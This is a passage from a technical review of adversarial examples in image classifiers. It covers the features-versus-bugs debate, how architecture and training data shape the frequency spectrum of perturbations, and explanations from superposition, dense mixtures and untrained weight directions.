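| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its target almost as often as PGD does, but its perturbations hardly work on other networks, including ones the attack did not use. A network trained on the perturbed images learns to associate the visible shapes with the shifted labels and almost never gives the true label. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant, so what an attacker finds depends on the search method.

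Even with PGD, the network here preferred non-robust features less strongly than in the original experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Under the L-infinity budget, it learned more from the visible shapes than from the perturbations. The strong preference in the original experiment therefore depends partly on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed data in which no fine pattern is useful. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to tell individual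 images apart by their pixel noise, which made it sensitive to fine detail unrelated to the classes.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some do. They also think the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer supports their explanation of why ordinary ones do. In the original experiments, ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images, and Nakkiran's result fits that trend.

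### Tests from 2026

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary PGD perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels. Perturbations built by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is more informative than the 7.8% because visible shapes do not predict random labels, so they can't pull the network towards wrong answers. Accuracy was low because the perturbations gave the network almost nothing to learn.

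They then measured how many ordinary perturbations are bugs in this sense. For each successful perturbation, they took the change it caused in the outputs of four other networks and divided it by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation works only on the attacked network, and a score near 1 means it changes the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would.

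With a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the perturbations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So many perturbations with small budgets could be bugs, while nearly all of those at 8/255 change something that other networks also use. But the part of the pattern that other networks use may be small, because the score only measures the perturbation's effect on them.

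Non-transferring perturbations are also more fragile than ordinary PGD ones. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured perturbed images, as they had done during training. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to their true label. So at the large budget used in this test, 16/255, the effect of ordinary PGD perturbations doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

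Training can reduce the bugs without making the shared features less fragile. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of perturbations scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 length needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38. This suggests two separate weaknesses. One comes from useful but fragile patterns, and the other could come from overfitting, as with the black and white images, or from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

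Crawford and colleagues also tested the altered images that had made standard training more robust. A network trained on their version of these images was 42.2% accurate against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network's was 61.6%. Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255 again changed shared features, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them.

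Useful non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. Accuracy on unaltered images was well above chance in all five. For example, it was 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Because the labels were random, some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh measured.

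Mouton and colleagues then tested the networks on images altered by blurring, compression, noise and contrast changes. On tissue slides, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. Networks trained only on the relabelled images dropped to just above chance on four of the five collections. Blurring and compression remove fine detail, so we would expect accuracy to fall if the networks relied on patterns made of it, although these averages also include changes that affect all frequencies.

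The patterns may be useful only for some kinds of learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them with methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features were of little use to these methods, while robust features remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for learning from labels than to general properties of the images.

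Even in ordinary classification, a pattern that predicts the label on average can be wrong for a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. In the linear example, too, the high-frequency direction points to the wrong class for 31% of images, and because its weight is large, it usually determines the prediction even when the low-frequency direction is right.

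## How architecture and training data set the frequencies

If an attack exploits patterns that a network has learned, the perturbation's frequencies should depend on which patterns in the training images predict the labels and which of those the architecture learns easily. Researchers have tested this by running the same attack on networks with different layers or different training images.

### The earlier view

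In 2019, Yin and colleagues called it a common hypothesis that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to expect this in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original, and a high-frequency part, which people could barely see. For some test images, a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly. If a network relies on detail that people barely see, an attacker can change that detail without anyone noticing.

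Other results from Wang and colleagues suggest this is only part of the explanation. A network trained on the low-frequency parts alone got 75.2% of ordinary test images right, while one trained on the high-frequency parts alone got 10.0%, the same as guessing. They also smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack.

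Yin and colleagues also had doubts about the hypothesis. The perturbations they measured were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. They also added striped waves with an L2 norm of 4 to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and found that a standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They concluded that removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, should not be expected to stop an attacker, who can search the remaining frequencies.

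### Why small shared filters might favour fine detail

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traces the high frequencies to the small filters of convolutional networks. The argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. On a row of 32 pixels, a filter as wide as the row can be a pure wave, with all its power at one frequency, while a filter one pixel wide has equal power at every frequency. A filter three pixels wide is between these extremes, with its power spread over a range of frequencies, because three pixels are too few to distinguish a wave with 2 cycles across the row from one with 3.

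The argument also needs a result that Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 for linear networks, which have no rectifiers. Such a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with overall weights β, and many choices of β fit the training labels equally well. Gradient descent tends towards the β with the smallest value of a certain penalty, although nobody added that penalty to the loss. For a fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, the penalty is the L2 length of β. For a network with L layers and shared filters as wide as the image, it is

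(Σ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L))^(L/2)

where β̂ₖ is the strength of wave k in β. This penalty favours a few strong waves over many weak ones. With four layers, two waves of strength 1 cost 4, while a single wave with the same total energy costs 1.41. Under the L2 penalty, both cost 1.41.

Full-width filters favour a small number of frequencies, which can be low or high. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that smaller filters cannot concentrate the energy in β on a few low frequencies, so more of it has to go to high ones.

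However, the uncertainty principle only sets a minimum for how far the energy spreads. A filter with weights (1, 1, 1) is a blur, with about 92% of its power in the lower half of the frequency range, while a filter with weights (1, −1, 1) has the same share in the upper half. Stacking two blurs leaves less than 1% of the power in the upper half, which contradicts the inequality that Ortega Caro and colleagues use to extend their proof from one filter to several layers. Small filters therefore make fine detail easy to learn but don't force a network to use it.

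Ortega Caro and colleagues found the predicted tendency in linear networks with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Smaller filters had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and the difference grew with network depth.

### One attack on four kinds of network

Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four architectures on CIFAR-10 to find out which property of a convolution matters. They tested linear and nonlinear versions, with one or three hidden layers. A locally connected network has small filters like a convolutional one, but learns separate weights for each position.

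| Network | Each unit sees | Weights shared across positions | Spectrum of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whole image | No | Many waves, less high-frequency energy |
| Full-width convolution | Whole image | Yes | Few waves, less high-frequency energy |
| Locally connected | Small patch | No | Less high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers |
| Small-filter convolution | Small patch | Yes | Most high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers |

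Each network was tested with the same PGD attack, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, and the attack succeeded every time. High frequencies dominated the perturbations only when the filters were both small and shared. The pattern was the same for PGD with L2 and L1 budgets and for a different attack method.

Comparing the last two rows is especially useful because it can hold the effects of pooling and striding constant. A locally connected network and a small-filter convolutional network can have the same connections between units and differ only in whether the weights are shared. The difference in their perturbations then likely comes from the weights they learned.

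Ortega Caro and colleagues tested more directly which frequencies the networks tend to use. For each class, they generated a random set of waves from 20% or 10% of the frequencies and added it to every training and test image of that class, so that the waves could be used to identify the class. The table gives the nonlinear networks' test accuracy.

| Network | No clue | Clue in 20% of frequencies | Clue in 10% of frequencies |
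|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48.5% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| Full-width convolution | 52.4% | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Small-filter convolution | 56.7% | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Reducing the share of frequencies from 20% to 10% removes about half of the clue. The fully connected network did worse as a result, but the full-width network did better, as we would expect if it is biased toward using a few strong waves.

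In another version, the clue occupied a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues made it much weaker at high frequencies, where photographs themselves have little energy. These are the accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers, which reach at most about 41% without a clue:

| Network | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
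| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All four kinds of network can detect the clue, because doing so takes only a weighted sum of the pixels. The differences between them therefore come from what training favours in each architecture. Depth also matters, since the small-filter network with one hidden layer reached only 53.6% with the high-frequency clue.

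The preference also depends on the training data. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, but on handwritten digits all four architectures had perturbations with much the same spectrum. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer uses almost no convolution. It cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly combines information from all the patches. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, and stopped training a ResNet-18 at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Under the same PGD attack, the transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations.

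The step in a transformer that converts image patches into numbers uses the same weights for every patch, so it is a convolution. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compared larger networks on ImageNet. They ran ordinary PGD, then kept only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of the finished perturbation. The table shows accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

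| Network | Unaltered | Low part | High part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |

Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer made it more accurate on unaltered images but much more sensitive to the high-frequency part of the perturbation. Shao and colleagues suggest that these layers pick up edges and lines that recur in the training images. The whole perturbation defeated all four networks, and the transformer had an advantage only at smaller budgets. At a budget of 0.001, for example, ViT-B/16 kept 48.9% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 28.2%.

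*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, notes that early claims that transformers are more robust often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues also used pre-trained ViT models, but they found that convolutional networks pre-trained on even larger datasets were no more robust than ordinary ones. The review also describes attacks that hurt transformers far more than convolutional networks by slightly shifting the positions of an image's component waves.

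### Changing the training images

The case for the data comes mainly from *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, whose frequency-filtered attack is called DCT-PGD. If D is the discrete cosine transform, g the input gradient, and M a mask that is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, each step for an L-infinity budget is

α · sign(D⁻¹(M · D(g)))

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks, with frequencies numbered from 0 (broadest) to 63 (finest). When the attack targeted one frequency at a time, high frequencies worked best on a standard CIFAR-10 network, while low to middle frequencies worked best on ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller dataset with smaller pictures). The derivative of the network's largest output score showed the same contrast between the datasets. The contrast also appeared with VGG-16, with an L2 budget, and with shrunken ImageNet pictures. On this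 evidence, whether perturbations are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the training data.

Experiments that removed frequencies during training support this. Randomly dropping 90% of the lowest 16 frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest 16 made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways, however, including their classes and number of images. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports a more controlled test, which used a version of DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation within each frequency band that changes the label. For standard networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits, this perturbation was short at low frequencies and long at high ones,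 but on CIFAR-10 its length was nearly uniform across frequencies.

They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. These contained the same information as the originals, and the architectures were unchanged. For ImageNet and the digits, the short perturbations largely moved to the high frequencies, where the useful patterns now were. The match was not exact, so the architecture probably still had some influence.

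Removing useful patterns from the training images also affected how large perturbations had to be. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that contained only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. It still classified 89.67% of test images correctly, but high-frequency perturbations now had to be much larger to change its predictions.

A network may also ignore useful information. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on narrow frequency bands of ImageNet. Accuracy was above 50% for every band they tried up to a frequency of 120, a range that covers nearly all the detail in a 224-pixel image, compared with 73.2% for the full images. ImageNet's high frequencies are therefore informative, and networks trained on full images prefer low-to-middle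 frequencies because of which patterns training selects.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a different conclusion about TinyImageNet. They removed the high frequencies from finished adversarial images and then gradually restored them. As they did so, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to 0%. They found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and concluded that middle and high frequencies cause the errors in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers.

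DCT-PGD measures how well an attacker can do within a frequency band, while Chen and colleagues test which parts of an unrestricted perturbation change the label. An unrestricted attack can rely on high frequencies even if a low-frequency attack would also have worked.

Filtering also makes low frequencies look less harmful than they are. A network trained on sharp images recognises few heavily blurred ones, so a perturbation can't lower its accuracy much further. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by exchanging frequencies between clean and adversarial images, which kept the images sharp. On a standard ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies still caused most of the drop in accuracy.

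A perturbation can also disrupt different frequencies from the ones it contains. Zhang, Luo and colleagues attacked images that a network could recognise from low frequencies alone. Even when the attack changed only low frequencies, the network often still recognised the image from its lowest frequencies and went wrong once the higher ones were included. They conclude that low-frequency attacks disturb how the network uses fine detail, which then determines the label. A test that restores frequencies gradually could therefore make a low-frequency perturbation look like a high-frequency one.

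What counts as a high frequency depends on image size. The finest wave in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles across the image. In a 224-pixel ImageNet image, the finest has 112, so 16 cycles is a seventh of the way up the range. Shao and colleagues' high-frequency part starts at about this point and includes 73% of all frequencies, while their low-frequency part includes 2%. Much of what they call high would count as low in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, which divides the range in the middle. Shao and colleagues' table is therefore better for comparing networks than for comparing low and high frequencies within one network.

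Some measurements also depend on the photograph. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, split clean and adversarial images into bands and computed the cosine similarity between the two versions of each band. They found the lowest similarity in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. If the perturbation is at right angles to the image within a band, the similarity is

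1/√(1 + r²)

where r is the perturbation's length divided by the image's. A perturbation of length 1 gives a similarity of 0.99995 where the image has length 100, but 0.89 where it has length 2. By this measure, even a perturbation with equal energy in every band would seem concentrated wherever the photograph is faint, which is usually at high frequencies. Chen and colleagues' comparison of spectra has the same property, because it divides the adversarial image's spectrum by the clean image's.

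The frequencies a network is vulnerable to also depend on whether the perturbation is adapted to that network. Yin and colleagues added fixed waves with a random sign and found that a standard ImageNet network was robust to the lowest frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the most effective combination of waves for each image and found low frequencies the easiest to exploit. Both findings can hold because a network can be robust to a typical low-frequency change and still be vulnerable to a carefully chosen one.

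The choice of norm seems to matter less than the dataset or architecture, since differences between datasets and between architectures persisted under L2 budgets. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues had to build a version of their L-infinity attack without the sign and clipping operations to keep it inside its frequency band.

### What a fixed attack rules out

The spectrum can change during training, even with the same architecture, training images and attack. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 repeatedly while it was learning CIFAR-10. Early in training, the perturbations were larger and mostly low-frequency. As training continued, they became smaller and moved to higher frequencies. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that a network learns low-frequency patterns first and high-frequency ones later.

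The attack alone cannot explain the frequencies of a perturbation. PGD applies the same sign operation and projection at every stage of training, and to networks with and without shared weights, yet the perturbations' spectra differ. The architecture cannot explain the change during training either, because it stays fixed while the weights change.

The attack method also affects the frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that searches the compressed representation of an image-generating model instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, while those from the pixel-based attacks it was compared with extend to higher frequencies.

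## Feature interference and untrained directions in the weights

A network might learn only patterns that people would recognise and still have an input gradient that looks like noise, if it stores those patterns so that they overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet labels from 512 activations. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions for the 1,000 labels have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

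### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer represents each feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and its activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength aᵢ. A later layer reads the strength of a target feature t by projecting the activations onto vₜ. The result is

aₜ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vₜ), summed over all the other features

The second term is the interference. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap vᵢ · vₜ must be at least about 0.2 in size, so we can take every overlap to be 0.2 or −0.2.

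An ordinary image contains only a few of the features. If five of them are present at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about 0.2 × √5 = 0.45. The network can remove interference of this size by subtracting 0.5 from the reading and setting negative results to zero.

An attacker can instead change each of the 99 other features by only 0.1, raising those with positive overlap and lowering those with negative overlap. The interference is then 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.98, so the target feature appears strongly active in the network even though it is absent. With random signs, the same changes would typically add up to 0.2. Gradient attacks on pixels are stronger than random noise for the same reason.

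The 99 small changes have a combined L2 length of about 1. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would raise the reading by 1. The best attack of that length changes the target and the other features together. When n features share m dimensions evenly, it raises the reading by √(n/m), which here is √5, or about 2.24. Vulnerability should therefore grow with the number of features per dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported this pattern in small networks, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

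### Why the sum might look like noise

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists six facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain, including that perturbations look like noise. On this account, an attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. A perturbation that makes a model classify a panda as a gibbon might contain faint traces of wheels, brickwork and lettering, which a person might recognise separately but not when they are added together.

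None of their experiments tests this. The experiments measure how vulnerable networks are and how many features the networks use, but not what the perturbations look like. The inputs to their toy networks are lists of feature strengths with no positions, so spatial frequency is not defined for them.

The argument also explains only the lack of recognisable content, not the fine grain. A sum of patterns can't contain a frequency that all of them lack, so if the 99 patterns are smooth, their sum is smooth too. The fine grain would have to come from the features or from the layers that the gradient passes back through.

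### Toy networks and ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks differed in how often each feature was present, from every input down to one input in ten. Rare features seldom occur together, so letting them overlap causes little error, and this overlap, called superposition, increased as the features became rarer. The attack added a little random noise and took one gradient step, with an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair makes the other's reading negative, and the network discards negative readings.

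They then trained new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and perturbed inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks used fewer features per dimension than those trained only on ordinary inputs. In the pair they compared in detail, average interference was about half as large after adversarial training. The new networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

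Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the drop in superposition and asked which features disappear. In one test with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones, which Elimadi identifies with non-robust features. However, the strong features made the inputs long, and the attack budget was again a tenth of the average input's length. I estimate from the settings that this budget was nearly five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping the weak features would have done little to improve the network's performance.

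Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. They trained these on ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

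They also counted the dictionary features that each image activated. In ResNet-18's last stage, unaltered images activated 126 on average and PGD images activated 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. But FGSM images activated only 128, and the comparison did not include random noise.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, are more cautious. They point out that Gorton and Lewis did not test what else might affect the reconstruction error. They also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that adversarial training can increase it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

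### Predicting a perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a toy classifier in which the best attack has a formula. The input lists the evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A matrix E compresses the input into a few dimensions, and the network scores each class c by projecting the result onto a direction w_c. The perturbation that most increases the score of class t relative to class s, for a given L2 length, is

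δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class mostly line up with that class's own direction. An attack from class s to class t therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). Suppose that three classes share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. An attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the source nor the target of the attack. If the third direction is (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack does not change the evidence for class 3.

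PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weak evidence about superposition, because the network is linear and the formula is its input gradient. In an independent replication, the same match appeared in networks without superposition, where the attacks pointed in the predicted direction but failed to change the label.

The effect of crowding is better evidence. The table gives accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.2 for the original experiment and the replication. The replication trained for longer and used a stronger attack than the original code.

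| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The number of classes alone can't explain the decline. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% in the original experiment, but eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged.

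They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow bottleneck layer before the class scores, and attacked them using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score and correlated this with the overlap w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out the original and target classes because the attack changes those scores by design.

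| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In a narrow bottleneck, the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack well, but part of the correlation comes from geometry alone. Any perturbation that favours class t over class s must move the activations in a direction within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s. In two dimensions, if the classes were evenly spread, a random choice among those directions would give an average correlation of about 0.64. This average falls as dimensions are added.

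The last column shows that widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes, but the networks remained almost as easy to fool. This is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues point out that if the cause were a lack of capacity, robustness would have improved with ordinary accuracy. The result also means that overlap between the class directions can't account for most of the vulnerability in the widest network. Overlaps in earlier layers might, but this experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

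### Objections to the toy networks

Critics of the 2022 result suggested that a network with more features might be easier to fool simply because the attacker has more features to exploit. One reply was that a toy network without superposition passes each feature to its own output, so changing one feature can't disturb the others. The later test with one class at right angles supports this reply, since the attacks did not use that class, which was available but did not overlap with the others.

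A second objection is that the measure of features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights. It is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling every weight would quadruple it, even though many classifiers would still assign the same labels. Defenders answered that the toy network can't rescale its weights freely because it uses the same ones to store features and to read them back, but they agreed that the measure doesn't carry over to other networks. Critics also noted that the size of the starting weights usually depends on a layer's width, which could affect robustness. This can't explain the trend that Gorton and Lewis found, because all their toy networks had 20 hidden units.

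The most substantial objection comes from larger networks. If narrow layers force features to overlap, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. One reply was that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. But a narrow layer that carries the same information as a wide one has to pack it more densely. The disagreement is over whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a whole network, and the toy experiments can't resolve it.

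### Mixtures that form without overlap

Training can leave a similar weakness even when every feature has its own dimension. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a two-layer network whose inputs combine a few patterns from a set of d, all at right angles to one another. Each pattern mᵢ counts for or against the label with a weight sᵢ. After standard training, many hidden units have weights of roughly the form

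mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ sᵢmᵢ, summed over all patterns except j

where k is the typical number of patterns in an input. The first term detects one pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other pattern.

With d = 10,000 and k = 50, each pattern in the mixture has a weight of about 0.005. Ignoring constants, an ordinary input of length 1 contains few of the patterns, so it changes the mixture's output by at most about k/d, or 0.005. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes the output by k/√d, or 0.5, which is 100 times as much.

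The mixture builds up because each training step adds to the weights a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, which includes the sum of all the sᵢmᵢ. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixture, so training doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause.

The resulting perturbation is a faint sum of all the patterns, and a person would probably not recognise it. It follows from the data and the labels, so it is not random, and the same direction works on networks with different starting weights. As with superposition, whether the perturbation looks grainy depends on the patterns in the sum.

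### Directions that training never reaches

Pictures of handwritten digits often have black corners. Suppose a corner pixel has the value 0 in every training image. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight on that pixel is an error signal multiplied by the pixel's value, so it is always 0. The weight keeps the random value it had before training, and an attacker can exploit it by making the corner brighter.

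Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this to any direction in which the data never vary. Write ŵᵢ for the part of hidden unit i's weights that lies in those directions. To lower a positive output, their perturbation is proportional to

Σ ŵᵢ over units that lower the output − Σ ŵᵢ over units that raise it

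Every ŵᵢ still consists of random starting values, so the perturbation is a sample of Gaussian noise within those directions. It fools the network only because the weights contain the same noise. The perturbation has the same direction for every image, apart from its sign.

The proof that this perturbation changes the label requires far more unused directions than hidden units. For images with 784 pixels, this restricts the proof to networks with at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of the proof technique. Their proof that the gradient is large in the unused directions doesn't require this condition.

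They also tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits, after reducing the images to 32 of their 784 dimensions. When they made the first layer's starting weights smaller, attacks in the unused directions and unrestricted attacks both needed larger perturbations. The perturbation size needed for attacks within the 32 dimensions hardly changed.

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, but training is slow in the directions where they vary little. In a linear model with squared error, T steps of size η leave a fraction (1 − ησ²)ᵀ of a weight's starting value, where σ² is the variance in that direction. After 10,000 steps of size 0.1, almost nothing remains if the variance is 1, but 90% remains if it is 0.0001. Photographs vary least at high frequencies, so the leftover weights would be fine-grained as well as random, and perturbations built from them would look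 like static.

Common training practices weaken this effect. Many training programs shrink all the weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by one part in 10,000, less than 1% of an untrained weight remains after 50,000 steps. Convolutional networks also have fewer directions to leave untrained, since a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights and is applied to patches from every part of every picture. In experiments on image networks, Allen-Zhu and Li found that most neurons' trained weights had little correlation with their starting values.

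### Random or merely unfamiliar

Of these accounts, only the untrained-directions account predicts a perturbation that is random in the sense of being unrelated to the training data. The dense-mixture account predicts an unfamiliar pattern that recurs in every new network trained on the same data.

With superposition, how random a perturbation is depends on how much the data constrain the arrangement of the features. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy classifiers from different starting weights. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, the overlaps between classes were similar from one training run to the next (correlations of 0.80 to 0.99), so the part of a perturbation that depends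 on them is mostly unfamiliar rather than random.

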